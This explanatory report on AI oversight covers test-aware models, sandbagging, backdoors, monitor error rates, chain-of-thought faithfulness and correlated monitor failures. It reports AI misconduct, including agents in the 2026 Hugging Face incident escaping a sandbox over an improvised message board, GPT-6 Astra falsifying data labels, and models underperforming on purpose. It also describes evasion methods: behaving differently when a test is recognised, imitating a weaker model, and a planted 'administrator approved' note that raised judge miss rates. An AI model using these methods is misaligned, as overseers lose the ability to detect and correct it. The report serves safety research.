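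Agarwal turns this into a theorem about verifiers, using simple models that each have a threshold between 0 and 1 and output 1 when the input exceeds it. A model counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of inputs, so its threshold can be at most 0.05. A model with threshold 0.04 is aligned and one with threshold 0.06 isn't, yet they can differ only on inputs from 0.04 to 0.06. Any n queries leave a gap at least 1/(n + 1) wide, and the verifier can't distinguish models whose thresholds lie inside the same gap. If the boundary between aligned and misaligned models falls in the middle of that gap, a sound verifier must wrongly reject aligned models over a range at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide.

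The bound is correct but easy to avoid in this example, because it depends on placing the boundary after the verifier has chosen its queries. A verifier that knows the rule can query the input 0.05. If the output is 1, the threshold is below 0.05 and the model is aligned. This query gives the right verdict unless the threshold is exactly 0.05. Real systems rarely allow this, because nobody knows which inputs mark the boundary.

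The argument also doesn't cover verifiers that read the model. Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself, but assumes in the proof that it learns only from answers to queries. A verifier that could read the threshold would need no queries. In Agarwal's experiment, a sound verifier that calculated with ranges of values certified a small trained network on 49% of a square region of inputs, covering infinitely many inputs without querying them one by one. It failed on larger parts of the region, either because its bounds were too loose or because the network broke the rule there.

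Agarwal claims that the finite-sample barrier would remain even if P equalled NP, which would make many hard computations fast. This is true for a verifier that can only query the model. But if P equalled NP, a verifier with access to the weights could quickly and exactly check the properties of ReLU networks discussed earlier, so the barrier would disappear for those properties.

### Tests that the model can recognise

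The gap between tests and real use matters more if the model can recognise a test. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that finite tests can't distinguish two models that behave identically in the tests and differently elsewhere. The theorem adds little, because one of its assumptions is that such a pair of models exists. The paper's more useful result concerns how far one model's behaviour can change between tests and real use:

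V ≤ √(2 × I).

V is the largest difference between tests and use in the probability of any set of actions. I is the information, in nats, that everything the model sees carries about whether it is in a test. If I is zero, the model must behave the same way in tests and in use.

Santos-Grueiro describes an agent that must cross a grid containing lava. Guardrails are always present in tests but only half the time in real use. The agent takes a safe route when it sees guardrails and a dangerous shortcut when it doesn't. It therefore takes the shortcut in none of the tests and half of the real cases, a difference of 50 percentage points. If tests and real cases are equally common, I is about 0.22, so the bound allows a difference of up to 66 points.

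The formula suggests making tests resemble real use so closely that the model has little evidence to tell them apart. But even a small difference between the two is enough to allow rare violations. An assistant that never pays a fraudster in tests and does so in 1% of real cases has a V of only 0.01 for that action. The bound also covers everything the model sees, so if testers avoid putting real bank details in their invoices, that alone may let the model recognize the test.

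### What a test can certify about an ability

A model may be able to distinguish two inputs that look the same to an evaluator. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) represents this with a *partition*, which sorts all possible inputs into groups so that the evaluator can distinguish inputs in different groups but not inputs in the same group. For example, a monitor that sees only the amounts of payments puts every $100 payment in one group, whoever receives it, so it must reach the same conclusion about all of them.

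Suppose a model can make every distinction its evaluator can, and perhaps more. It could ignore the extra distinctions and respond as a less perceptive model would, and the evaluator would see nothing unusual. However, a model that can't distinguish a $50 invoice from a $500 one has to respond to both in the same way, so a test that includes both will expose it if the correct responses differ. Tests can therefore show that a model can make a distinction, but they can show that it can't only if we assume the model is cooperating.

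These results follow almost directly from the definitions, but they explain why it is a mistake to try to catch models that hide their abilities by flagging those that fail a test of fine distinctions. Mahran shows that, with exhaustive testing, this method flags every honest model that is too weak to make the distinctions and misses every capable model that presents itself as the evaluator's equal. Harder questions don't solve the problem if the evaluator's perception stays the same.

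A more discerning evaluator can catch a model that imitates a weaker one imperfectly, but no evaluator can detect a perfect imitation from behaviour alone. The proof shows only that a perfect imitation could exist. To produce one, the model would also need information about what the weaker model would output and the ability to compute those outputs.

An evaluator can change the model instead. Mahran discusses experiments in which Tice and colleagues added random noise to models' weights. When the models were told to underperform, noise raised their scores significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. One likely explanation is that noise disrupts the underperformance before it destroys the ability. The theorem about perfect imitation doesn't apply, because the altered model is no longer the one that was imitating.

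### Matching the remedy to the limit

The evaluator can also compare the model's account with a record the model can't alter. Suppose the assistant writes a daily report of its payments, and the bank's log lists amounts but not payees. A false amount in the report would contradict the log, but a false payee would go unnoticed. Mahran proves that, if the evaluator compares the two records and the model can't affect the log, the model can hide exactly those differences that its report would reveal but the log doesn't. A model's written reasoning is not an independent record, because the model produces it, although distorting the reasoning may also spoil the answer.

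The remedies differ from case to case:

| What the monitor misses | Does more computing help? | Does wider access help? |
|---|---|---|
| A request locked in a time-lock puzzle | Yes, if it has about as much as the model | Yes, after the model has opened the puzzle |
| A request encrypted for the model | Only if it can break the encryption | Yes, because the model contains the key |
| A signature-based backdoor in a classifier | Only if it can forge signatures | Partly, because the code may reveal the signature check |
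| A backdoor in a small network's random weights | Only if it can solve the underlying hard problem | No, because the inspector already has every weight |
| Different behaviour outside the tests | No | In principle, because the weights determine the behaviour |
| A false report of a payment | No | Yes, through a log that the model can't alter |

A monitor that can read the model's activations can sometimes need less compute than the model. Once the model has solved a puzzle that hides a request, the request is somewhere in its activations, so a probe might find it without solving the puzzle again. This works only if the probe can distinguish activations that contain the request from those that don't. Otherwise, a negative result doesn't show that the request is absent.

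Reading model B's weights can also give a monitor the information it lacked but leave it without enough computation to use it, because working out from the weights what B would do with every possible invoice may take impractically long. The backdoors in small networks show that even an inspector who has every weight may be unable to work out what a model would do.

### Does training produce such models?

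Ball and colleagues accept that the model in their main proof is contrived, but reply that artificial-looking weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain. A person designed that attack, so it is a good reason to worry about a model from an untrusted supplier, but a much weaker reason to expect ordinary training to produce a model that solves hidden puzzles.

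There is also evidence that *poisoning*, a common way of planting backdoors by adding misleading examples to a model's training data, can't produce the cryptographic kind. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence the model only through the labels on such examples. If the poisoning works, the training procedure has learned from those examples which inputs trigger the backdoor. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the same rule. So these attackers can't plant a backdoor whose trigger rule nobody can learn efficiently.

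Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two kinds of trigger that depended on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the trigger rose together with the easily learned kind, but both stayed at chance with the other kind.

The theorem applies only if the defender has correctly labelled examples of inputs that set off the trigger, and before an attack there may be none. It covers reconstructing a trigger, not detecting that one exists. It also excludes systems that consult an outside program, so it doesn't apply to an agent that can run encryption software.

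Informational limits apply to trained models much more readily, because a model can behave differently outside its tests just by depending on a feature that all the tests had, such as the guardrails, without any hidden puzzle. Santos-Grueiro used ordinary fine-tuning to make Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, comply when a prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation and behave differently in equivalent situations without the signal. He did this deliberately, so the experiment shows that training can produce such a model but not how often it does so by accident. A model that merely relies on the signal and one that uses it to deceive can give identical test results, so a developer who sees only those results can't distinguish them.

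## How often do AI monitors miss misbehaviour, and what does a measured error rate guarantee?

A monitor with all the information and time it needs can still misjudge an action, such as sending an email that may contain personal information. Its miss rate and false-alarm rate both depend on how suspicious an action must look before the monitor raises an alarm.

### The trade-off between misses and false alarms

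Most monitors give each action a score and raise an alarm if the score reaches a threshold. A lower threshold catches more violations but also flags more harmless actions. Suppose a crude monitor for leaks of personal information can detect only whether an email has an attachment and, if it has none, whether the text contains numbers:

| What the monitor detects | Share of leaking emails | Share of harmless emails |
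|---|---|---|
| Attachment | 60% | 5% |
| Numbers, no attachment | 30% | 25% |
| Neither | 10% | 70% |

If the monitor flags only emails with attachments, it misses 40% of leaks and flags 5% of harmless emails. If it also flags emails with numbers, it misses 10% of leaks and flags 30% of harmless emails. It can get error rates in between by flagging some emails at random. For example, if it flags every email with an attachment and a random half of the other emails with numbers, it misses 25% of leaks and flags 17.5% of harmless emails.

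No other rule that uses the same information can do better, because any such rule, however complicated, can differ only in how often it flags each of the three kinds of email. Flagging emails with attachments catches 12% of the leaks for each percentage point it adds to the false alarm rate. Flagging emails with numbers catches 1.2% per point, and flagging the rest catches about 0.14%. Flagging emails in that order therefore catches any given share of leaks with the fewest false alarms. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved the general result in 1933.

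Plotting the lowest possible false-alarm rate for each miss rate gives a curve, known in a slightly different form as the ROC curve. Ray applies the result to gates and concludes that, for a single decision, no rule, ensemble of judges or wrapper that uses the same information can achieve a lower false-alarm rate at the same miss rate. A wrapper is a program that processes a judge's output, for example by asking the judge twice and comparing its answers.

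A wrapper that receives only a judge's score can't beat the best curve for that score, but a more capable judge may get more out of the same email, and a judge that sees more than the email may do better still. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of tool calls with identical actions and instructions. In one call of each pair, the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from untrusted text that a tool had returned. A judge that sees only the action has to guess. When Ray also showed the judges where the instruction came from, a model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised call the higher score in 96.7% of pairs, counting ties as half. The figure was 56.1% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 50%, no better than guessing, for one with half a billion.

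Researchers often summarise a whole curve by the *area under the curve* (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen violation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless action, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor 1. Many different curves can have the same AUC. A developer who can tolerate only a few false alarms needs to know the miss rate at that low false-alarm rate, and Ray recommends that researchers report it.

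### Most alarms are false when violations are rare

Suppose a large company's AI assistant takes a million actions, of which 100 are violations. A monitor with a 5% miss rate and a 1% false-alarm rate catches 95 of the violations. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless actions, which is 9,999 false alarms. Fewer than 1 in 100 alarms is real, even though both error rates look low. At two minutes per alarm, a person would need about 336 hours to review them all. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000.

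OpenAI's monitor grades misbehaviour from 0 to 4, with 4 reserved for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the monitor has only ever given this grade by mistake or in synthetic tests of the monitor itself. Every grade-4 alarm outside those tests has therefore been false so far. Even an excellent monitor would produce only false alarms if there were nothing to find, so this record doesn't show that the monitor is bad.

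The harm a false alarm does depends on what happens next. Blocking 9,999 legitimate payments would make the assistant useless, but Korbak and colleagues point out that a high false-alarm rate can be acceptable if a flag only makes the model try again and trying again takes little time or compute. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) measured the effect of false alarms about reasoning mistakes, where each alarm told the model to reconsider its last step. After a false alarm, a Qwen model still completed 84.0% of its correct partial solutions correctly, while a Llama model completed only 53.4%.

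Such alarms help overall when more than l/(g + l) of them are justified, where g is how much a justified alarm raises the chance of a right answer and l is how much a false one lowers it. With g = 40% and l = 10%, the alarms break even when one in five is justified. The study found that more than 70% of alarms could be false and the model would still give more correct answers overall. The result does not carry over directly to misbehaviour, because a model that broke a rule on purpose may break it again.

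### How misses accumulate

A 5% miss rate is a 95% chance of catching one violation. If an agent attempts 20 violations and the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that it catches all of them is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At least one gets through with probability 64%. In general, with a miss rate β and H violations, this probability is

1 − (1 − β)ᴴ.

To keep it below 5% for 20 violations, the miss rate must be at most about 0.26%.

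These numbers apply to a monitor that blocks only the action it flags and lets the agent continue. If the monitor instead shuts the agent down at the first alarm, a violation gets through only if the monitor misses the first one, so the probability stays at 5%. The probability also changes if the errors aren't independent. A monitor that can't read Portuguese may miss all 20 violations in a Portuguese conversation and none in an English one, so its misses occur in fewer runs but do more damage in those runs.

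Blocking an action can also change what the agent does next. Ray describes two agents that behave identically without a gate to block actions, and whose actions a judge scores equally well. After a block, one agent stops and the other attempts a new violation. Tests without the gate can't distinguish the two agents, so they can't show how safe either will be with it. Ray also compared gates that keep the risk at 5% in a small mathematical model of an agent that may retry. The penalty for needless blocking was 0.551 for the best gate that remembers the whole history and 1.137 for the best gate with a fixed threshold.

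### What a clean test proves

Suppose testers give a monitor 3,000 violations and it catches them all. If its true miss rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is just under 0.1%. A higher miss rate would make the result even less likely, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most about 0.1%. When a monitor misses nothing, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. Showing with the same confidence that a miss rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a miss.

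The trials must be violations, because a monitor that stays silent during 3,000 harmless actions provides evidence only about its false-alarm rate. A perfect score also proves less when the test is small. Tether, the policy engine for coding agents, blocked 344 of 344 attacks, which by this calculation only puts its miss rate below about 0.9%. The trials must be independent too. If the 3,000 violations are slight variations on ten emails, they may provide little more evidence than ten trials would.

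The bound also holds only for cases drawn from the same distribution as the test, and a small change to the prompt can invalidate it. In an evaluation reported in OpenAI's system card, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task in which the model could falsify data labels. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs, which gives a bound of 0.015% for such prompts. Without the explanation, it falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, about 11 times the bound.

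Apollo was cautious even about the low rate without the explanation. In 41.1% of its test samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one, Astra's reasoning included the possibility that it was being evaluated. Given this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. More trials of the same kind would not help if Astra behaves differently when it recognises a test.

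### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

*Conformal calibration* uses past violations to choose a threshold that keeps the miss rate below a chosen target. It needs no assumptions about how good the monitor is:

1. Collect n known violations and have the monitor score them.
2. Choose a target miss rate δ, and find the largest whole number k for which k/(n + 1) is at most δ.
3. Set the threshold at the k-th lowest of the n scores, and flag everything that scores at least that much.

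With 99 past violations and a target of 5%, k is 5, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. The monitor will miss a new violation only if that violation's score is among the five lowest of all 100. If the new violation is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, the chance of a miss is at most 5%.

That condition, called *exchangeability*, requires that the new violation could just as well have been one of the old ones, so that its position in the sequence carries no information. It fails if the developer calibrated the monitor on leaked phone numbers and the assistant starts leaking medical details, or if the target adapts to the monitor.

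Even when the condition holds, the 5% is an average over all the sets of violations the developer might have collected. With 99 violations, about one set in 20 leads to a threshold whose true miss rate is above 9%. The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms. For a target of 5%, if there are fewer than 19 past violations, k is 0 and the only permitted choice is to flag everything.

A guarantee for a whole run needs much more data. Ray's simplest method divides the permitted risk equally among the steps. For a 5% risk over 20 steps, each step may have a miss rate of only 0.25%, and calibrating to that rate takes at least 399 past violations. He also shows how to calibrate on complete runs, which avoids the division but requires comparable runs.

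Ray kept the threshold fixed and added a 16-token note to the text that the judge reads. The note claimed that an administrator had already approved the action. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. If such a note can raise the miss rate by at most η at any threshold, Ray's guarantee weakens from δ to δ + Hη over H steps. Over 20 steps, an increase of one percentage point raises the guaranteed limit on risk from 5% to 25%.

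### Twenty-three judges and two gates

Ray compared 23 language models as judges by having them score 97 legitimate and 35 malicious instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data that an agent reads. Their AUCs ranged from 0.66 to 0.86. Larger models weren't consistently better, but 132 instructions were too few to detect moderate differences. The judges saw only the instructions, not the tool calls or their context, so they may do better or worse in practice.

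When Ray calibrated the judges for a 5% miss rate, every judge had to block everything, probably because the sample was so small. He repeatedly split the 35 malicious instructions in half, which left 17 or 18 for calibration. By the standard formula, that is too few for a 5% target, so even a perfect judge would have had to block everything.

At a higher target of 10%, the judge Gemma-2-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google, missed 1.0% of malicious instructions but blocked 78.0% of legitimate ones. At a target of 20%, it missed 13.8% of malicious instructions, although the uncertainty range for that estimate extends to 26.4%.

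Ray also ran an agent on 949 tasks with attacks, first without a gate and then with each of two gates:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 of 949 | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 12% | 30 of 949 | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 78% | 4 of 949 | 18.0% |

The stricter gate prevented about nine tenths of successful attacks, but it also blocked most of the agent's calls. Blocking 78% of calls at random would stop about 35 of the 45 attacks, if each attack depended on one call and the agent didn't retry. The judge's ability to recognise attacks may therefore account for only a small part of the improvement. The agent completed few tasks even without a gate, so blocking calls could not have lowered its success rate by much.

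Some attacks succeeded only when a gate was present. In a separate comparison of 389 matched tasks, the stricter gate prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only with it. The other gate prevented 29 attacks, but 22 others succeeded only with it. Some of these differences may be due to chance, but Ray takes them as evidence that a gate changes what the agent does afterwards.

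### Does written reasoning reveal what influenced the answer?

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect a model's chain of thought to reveal misbehaviour: hard tasks force the model to write out its reasoning, and it tends to do so on easier tasks too. Only the first reason offers much protection if the model has an incentive to hide its reasoning. Their 2025 paper does not measure miss rates.

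Emmons and colleagues found in 2025 that models struggle to evade a monitor when they need the written reasoning to reach their answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested whether this need is enough for monitoring to work. In one task, the model, Qwen3-8B, had to diagnose patients with one of ten thyroid conditions from 22 pieces of information. They used only cases in which it had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct answer without reasoning first.

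The researchers then removed one piece of information at a time and compared at least 1,000 responses with it and 1,000 without. For example, if the model is right in 50 of 100 responses when it knows the patient's sex and in 40 of 100 when it doesn't, at least 10 of the 50 correct answers depended on that fact. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers, and a record entry about the hormone thyroxine influenced at least 24%. Another language model read the written reasoning to check whether it used these facts. The reasoning almost never mentioned either influence.

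The model might have reasoned about other matters and taken the patient's sex into account only at the end. To test this, Bürger and colleagues took reasoning that the model had written without knowing the sex, inserted the fact into the prompt and had the model answer at once. This produced only about 7% of the usual effect, and 14% for the thyroxine entry. The facts must therefore have influenced the reasoning while the model was writing it, even though the influence wasn't stated in the text.

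An assistant could make the same kind of error when it decides which invoices to pay first. The suppliers' names might influence its choice while its reasoning discusses only due dates, and a monitor that reads the reasoning would find nothing wrong. However, Bürger and colleagues studied only harmless influences, on models with at most 31 billion parameters. They suggest that a monitor will do better when misbehaviour requires the model to reason about it over many consecutive steps. Favouring a supplier does not require this, though planning a theft may.

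Developers train models to reason briefly because long reasoning is expensive, and a related worry is that this may make the reasoning harder to monitor. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three small models with several methods that shorten their reasoning. In 11 of 15 settings, the reasoning became less useful for predicting how the model would answer similar questions, mostly because the answers had become less consistent.

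Monitoring was less affected. The researchers added a user's opinion or a misleading medical hint to a question, and a monitor that read only the model's reasoning had to tell whether the addition had changed the answer. The monitor usually did about as well as before the training, except when the reasoning had become far shorter. A model needs only one sentence to admit that it followed a user's opinion, so even brief reasoning can include the admission.

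### A monitor with the correct answer in front of it

A monitor can also fail when nothing is hidden. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had models look for security flaws in code. A jury of three OpenAI models then rated each analysis as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer.

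For one of the models under test, the jury chose the right label 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have scored 53%. Across all three models, human reviewers found 34 analyses incorrect, and the jury labelled only 4 of those incorrect. One analysis contained the false claim that null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text, would make a program write past the end of its memory. The whole jury accepted this, although the functions that measured and copied the text all stopped at the same null character.

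When Li and colleagues told the jury to demand quoted evidence for every claim, it went to the other extreme and accepted almost nothing. The stricter instruction changed which mistakes the jury made but didn't make it reliable. The sample is small, with 54 to 59 analyses per model, and two human experts agreed only moderately. The jury was also looking for technical errors, not misconduct. Still, the result shows that access to the relevant information doesn't guarantee a good verdict.

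Monitoring worked better in a second test by Li and colleagues, where a monitor correctly identified when a hint from an authority had changed a model's answer. But a simple rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well, so the test doesn't show that reading the reasoning helped.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The system card describes the tests behind this statement, in which a second model, the monitor, answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer or whether it had cheated on a coding task. OpenAI compared the monitor's performance when it could see only Astra's reasoning, only Astra's actions and outputs,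 or everything.

The score for each test combines the share of violations the monitor caught with the share of harmless cases it left alone, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol when the monitor saw only the reasoning and when it saw everything, but higher when the monitor saw only the actions.

Most of the decline with reasoning alone came from Astra writing shorter and sometimes empty reasoning. When OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, the gap nearly disappeared on some tests but remained on others. In one test where it remained, a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers, but Astra justified them in its reasoning as if it had reached them independently, much as in the thyroid experiment.

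The higher score for actions is only partly good news. On one test, Astra scored higher because it hid confidential figures less skilfully than GPT-5.6 Sol, though just as deliberately. Other differences were partly noise. For example, on a test of whether the models asked for consent, GPT-5.6 Sol's lower score at one setting came mostly from two missed cases.

OpenAI attributes the decline partly to the model needing to write down less of its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that Astra's time horizon on competition mathematics problems without written reasoning is 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimate is uncertain because Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. If it is roughly right, fewer tasks now require the model to write out its reasoning, which weakens the better of the two reasons that Korbak and colleagues gave for relying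 on this text.

Another worry is Astra's reported use of a *looped transformer*, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts feared other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. One change OpenAI found is that Astra can better control what it writes in its reasoning, though OpenAI is fairly sure the architecture didn't cause this. In tests, Astra sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI instructed it to.

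The decline makes another result in the system card harder to interpret. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its employees' use of Codex with both models. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, which OpenAI presents as evidence that Astra is better aligned. This comparison is reliable only if the monitor misses a similar share of each model's violations. If it had caught 80% of GPT-5.6 Sol's but only 37% of Astra's, each model would have committed about 91. A gap that large in detection rates is unlikely, because the serious category includes acts such as deleting cloud data without permission, which a monitor can often recognise from the actions alone. A smaller gap could still explain part of Astra's lower count.

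### Monitors that read activations

If models write less, monitors may have to rely more on activations. The probes that read activations often have high AUCs, but *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) found that a monitor with a high AUC can still miss many positive cases. Gao tested monitors that combine activations with observable features of a run. Their AUCs on two benchmarks were 0.957 and 0.935. At thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate, they caught only 64.2% and 71.9% of positive cases, respectively, so the monitor with the higher AUC missed a larger share. At a 10% false-alarm rate, they caught 74.2% and 78.2%.

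A third monitor had an AUC of 0.922 but caught none of 38 positive cases at its 5% threshold. This can happen if a few harmless cases score as more suspicious than every violation. Suppose 6% of harmless cases score above all the violations and the other 94% score below them. The AUC is then 0.94, but any threshold that flags at most 5% of harmless cases is above every violation's score, so the monitor catches none of them.

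On this third benchmark, Gao set thresholds for a false-alarm rate of 10%, but they produced rates between 18.7% and 20.0% on the test data. He regards the test as inconclusive because it contained 38 positive cases and he had required 40 in advance. Still, the false-alarm rate was about twice the target, which suggests that a threshold chosen on one set of data may not work on the next.

Gao also distinguishes error rates for single steps from those for whole tasks. If errors are independent, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate per step will raise at least one false alarm in about 18% of harmless 20-step tasks. The per-step rate can therefore greatly understate how often a monitor disrupts harmless tasks.

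A high AUC also doesn't show that a probe has found information that is missing from the text. Li and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a model's security analysis included certain steps, such as tracing how data moves through a program. The probes' AUCs were between 0.84 and 0.98, but classifiers that read only the text did about as well, so looking inside the model had no clear benefit for this task.

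### What the 2026 incidents reveal about missed violations

OpenAI noticed signs of trouble before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an internal team saw in late May that models were getting out of their sandbox and onto the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised another alert, which investigators traced to agents using an improvised message board. The evaluation continued, and Fortune (2026) reports that the main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July.

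A miss rate doesn't count correct alerts that nobody acts on. The June alert was correct and came 11 days before the main attack, but nobody stopped the agents in response. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) says that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The company has since changed both how it monitors and how it responds. CyberScoop reports that staff will now receive an alert within 30 minutes of a problem being detected, and that work will pause automatically if nobody resolves it.

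OpenAI also claims in its technical report that safeguards used in its products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. This was a test on a known case, like OpenAI's replay of the incident through its new monitoring, and outsiders haven't confirmed the claim. Redwood Research, which took part in an independent investigation, didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and wasn't asked to verify it.

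Developers can't calculate a monitor's miss rate from known incidents, because those include only the violations that somebody discovered. To estimate how many remain undiscovered, a developer has to examine activity that the monitor didn't flag. OpenAI does some of this by sending its reviewer a random 5% of the activity that its probes don't flag.

Reviewers learn little from even a large sample when violations are rare. In the example of a million actions, the monitor misses 5 violations among about 990,000 unflagged actions. A random 5% of these is nearly 50,000 actions, yet there is a 77% chance that it contains none of the 5. If the reviewers find nothing, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the monitor missed at most 58 violations. Since it caught 95, its miss rate could be as high as about 38%. This bound assumes that the reviewers would recognise every violation they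 saw.

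## Does it help to add more monitors, or to monitor the monitor?

When one monitor misses too many violations, a developer can add a second monitor to watch the same AI system, or add another system to check the first monitor's work. A second monitor helps only if it catches violations the first one misses, and a system that checks the monitor may need checking too.

### What a second monitor adds

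Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of violations, and the developer blocks any action that either of them flags. A violation gets through only if both monitors miss it. If their errors are independent, this happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If they always miss the same violations, it happens 10% of the time and the second monitor adds nothing. For two monitors with the same miss rate β and a correlation ρ between their errors, the joint miss rate is

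β² + ρβ(1 − β).

If the monitors' misses have a correlation of 0.5, both monitors miss 0.01 + 0.045 = 5.5% of violations. The second monitor catches 90% of all violations, but only 45% of those the first misses.

Adding monitors may help very little when their errors are correlated. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of violations. Half the time, a shared cause makes all the monitors succeed or fail together, and the other half they err independently. The errors of any two monitors then have a correlation of 0.5. Three monitors jointly miss 5.05% of violations, and adding more can't bring the rate below 5%. But errors can also offset each other. If one monitor misses only violations in Portuguese and another misses only violations in Polish, together they catch every violation.

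A second monitor also adds false alarms. If the monitors' errors are independent and each flags 5% of harmless actions, together they flag 9.75%. Blocking only the actions that both monitors flag would lower the false-alarm rate to 0.25% but raise the miss rate to 19%.

### Programs that fail together

Engineers faced the same problem with ordinary software. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer that most versions give. The method relies on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

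Students at universities in Virginia and California wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each version had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs.

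If the versions had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight versions failed. One version from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a single version from California failed on all of them too. Knight and Leveson counted failures on the same input whether or not the wrong outputs matched, so comparing the two versions' outputs might still have exposed some of these errors.

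About half of the faults involved more than one version. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds numbers. Others, checking whether three points lie on a straight line, tested for an angle of 0 or 180 degrees but not both. Programmers who never spoke to each other made the same mistakes, perhaps because parts of the problem were hard for everyone.

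The experiment used one small program written by students. It shows that extra versions can add much less than the assumption of independence predicts, not that they are useless. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the work, and Knight and Leveson objected in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had described it inaccurately.

When failures are very rare, testing can seldom show that monitors fail independently. If two monitors each miss 1 in 1,000 violations and their errors are independent, they jointly miss one in a million, but confirming that rate would take about three million test violations. Butler and Finelli likewise argue, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the low failure rates life-critical software needs.

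### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Language models have made it much cheaper to produce extra versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) says this has led people to experiment with the method again. Extra AI monitors are cheap too, but the models behind them may make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers that models give to multiple-choice questions. On a set of 14,042 questions answered by 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice among the three wrong options. On another set, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often.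 So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that better monitors may also be less independent.

Random choice is too low a baseline for shared errors, because some wrong answers are tempting to nearly everyone. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used other models' choices to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. Their measure is 0 if two models share wrong answers as often as this baseline predicts and 1 if they share them as often as possible. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, it averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs of models and 0.086 for the least similar.

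Tieman and Markou measured similarity by compressing two models' answers to unrelated, open-ended questions. The two texts share many patterns if they compress together to little more than the size of one alone. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference, with averages of 0.141 and 0.139 at the two extremes. A developer might use a compression test to choose monitors that are less likely to fail together, though the association was modest. Some of the remaining overlap may come from questions that are hard for every model, but a violation that is hard for every monitor to detect is just as dangerous.

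When models share mistakes, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of 15 models answered 90.5% of questions correctly, but a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the votes don't show which one. With monitors, unlike with exam answers, a developer can let any single alarm trigger a closer review instead of taking a vote, though this produces more false alarms.

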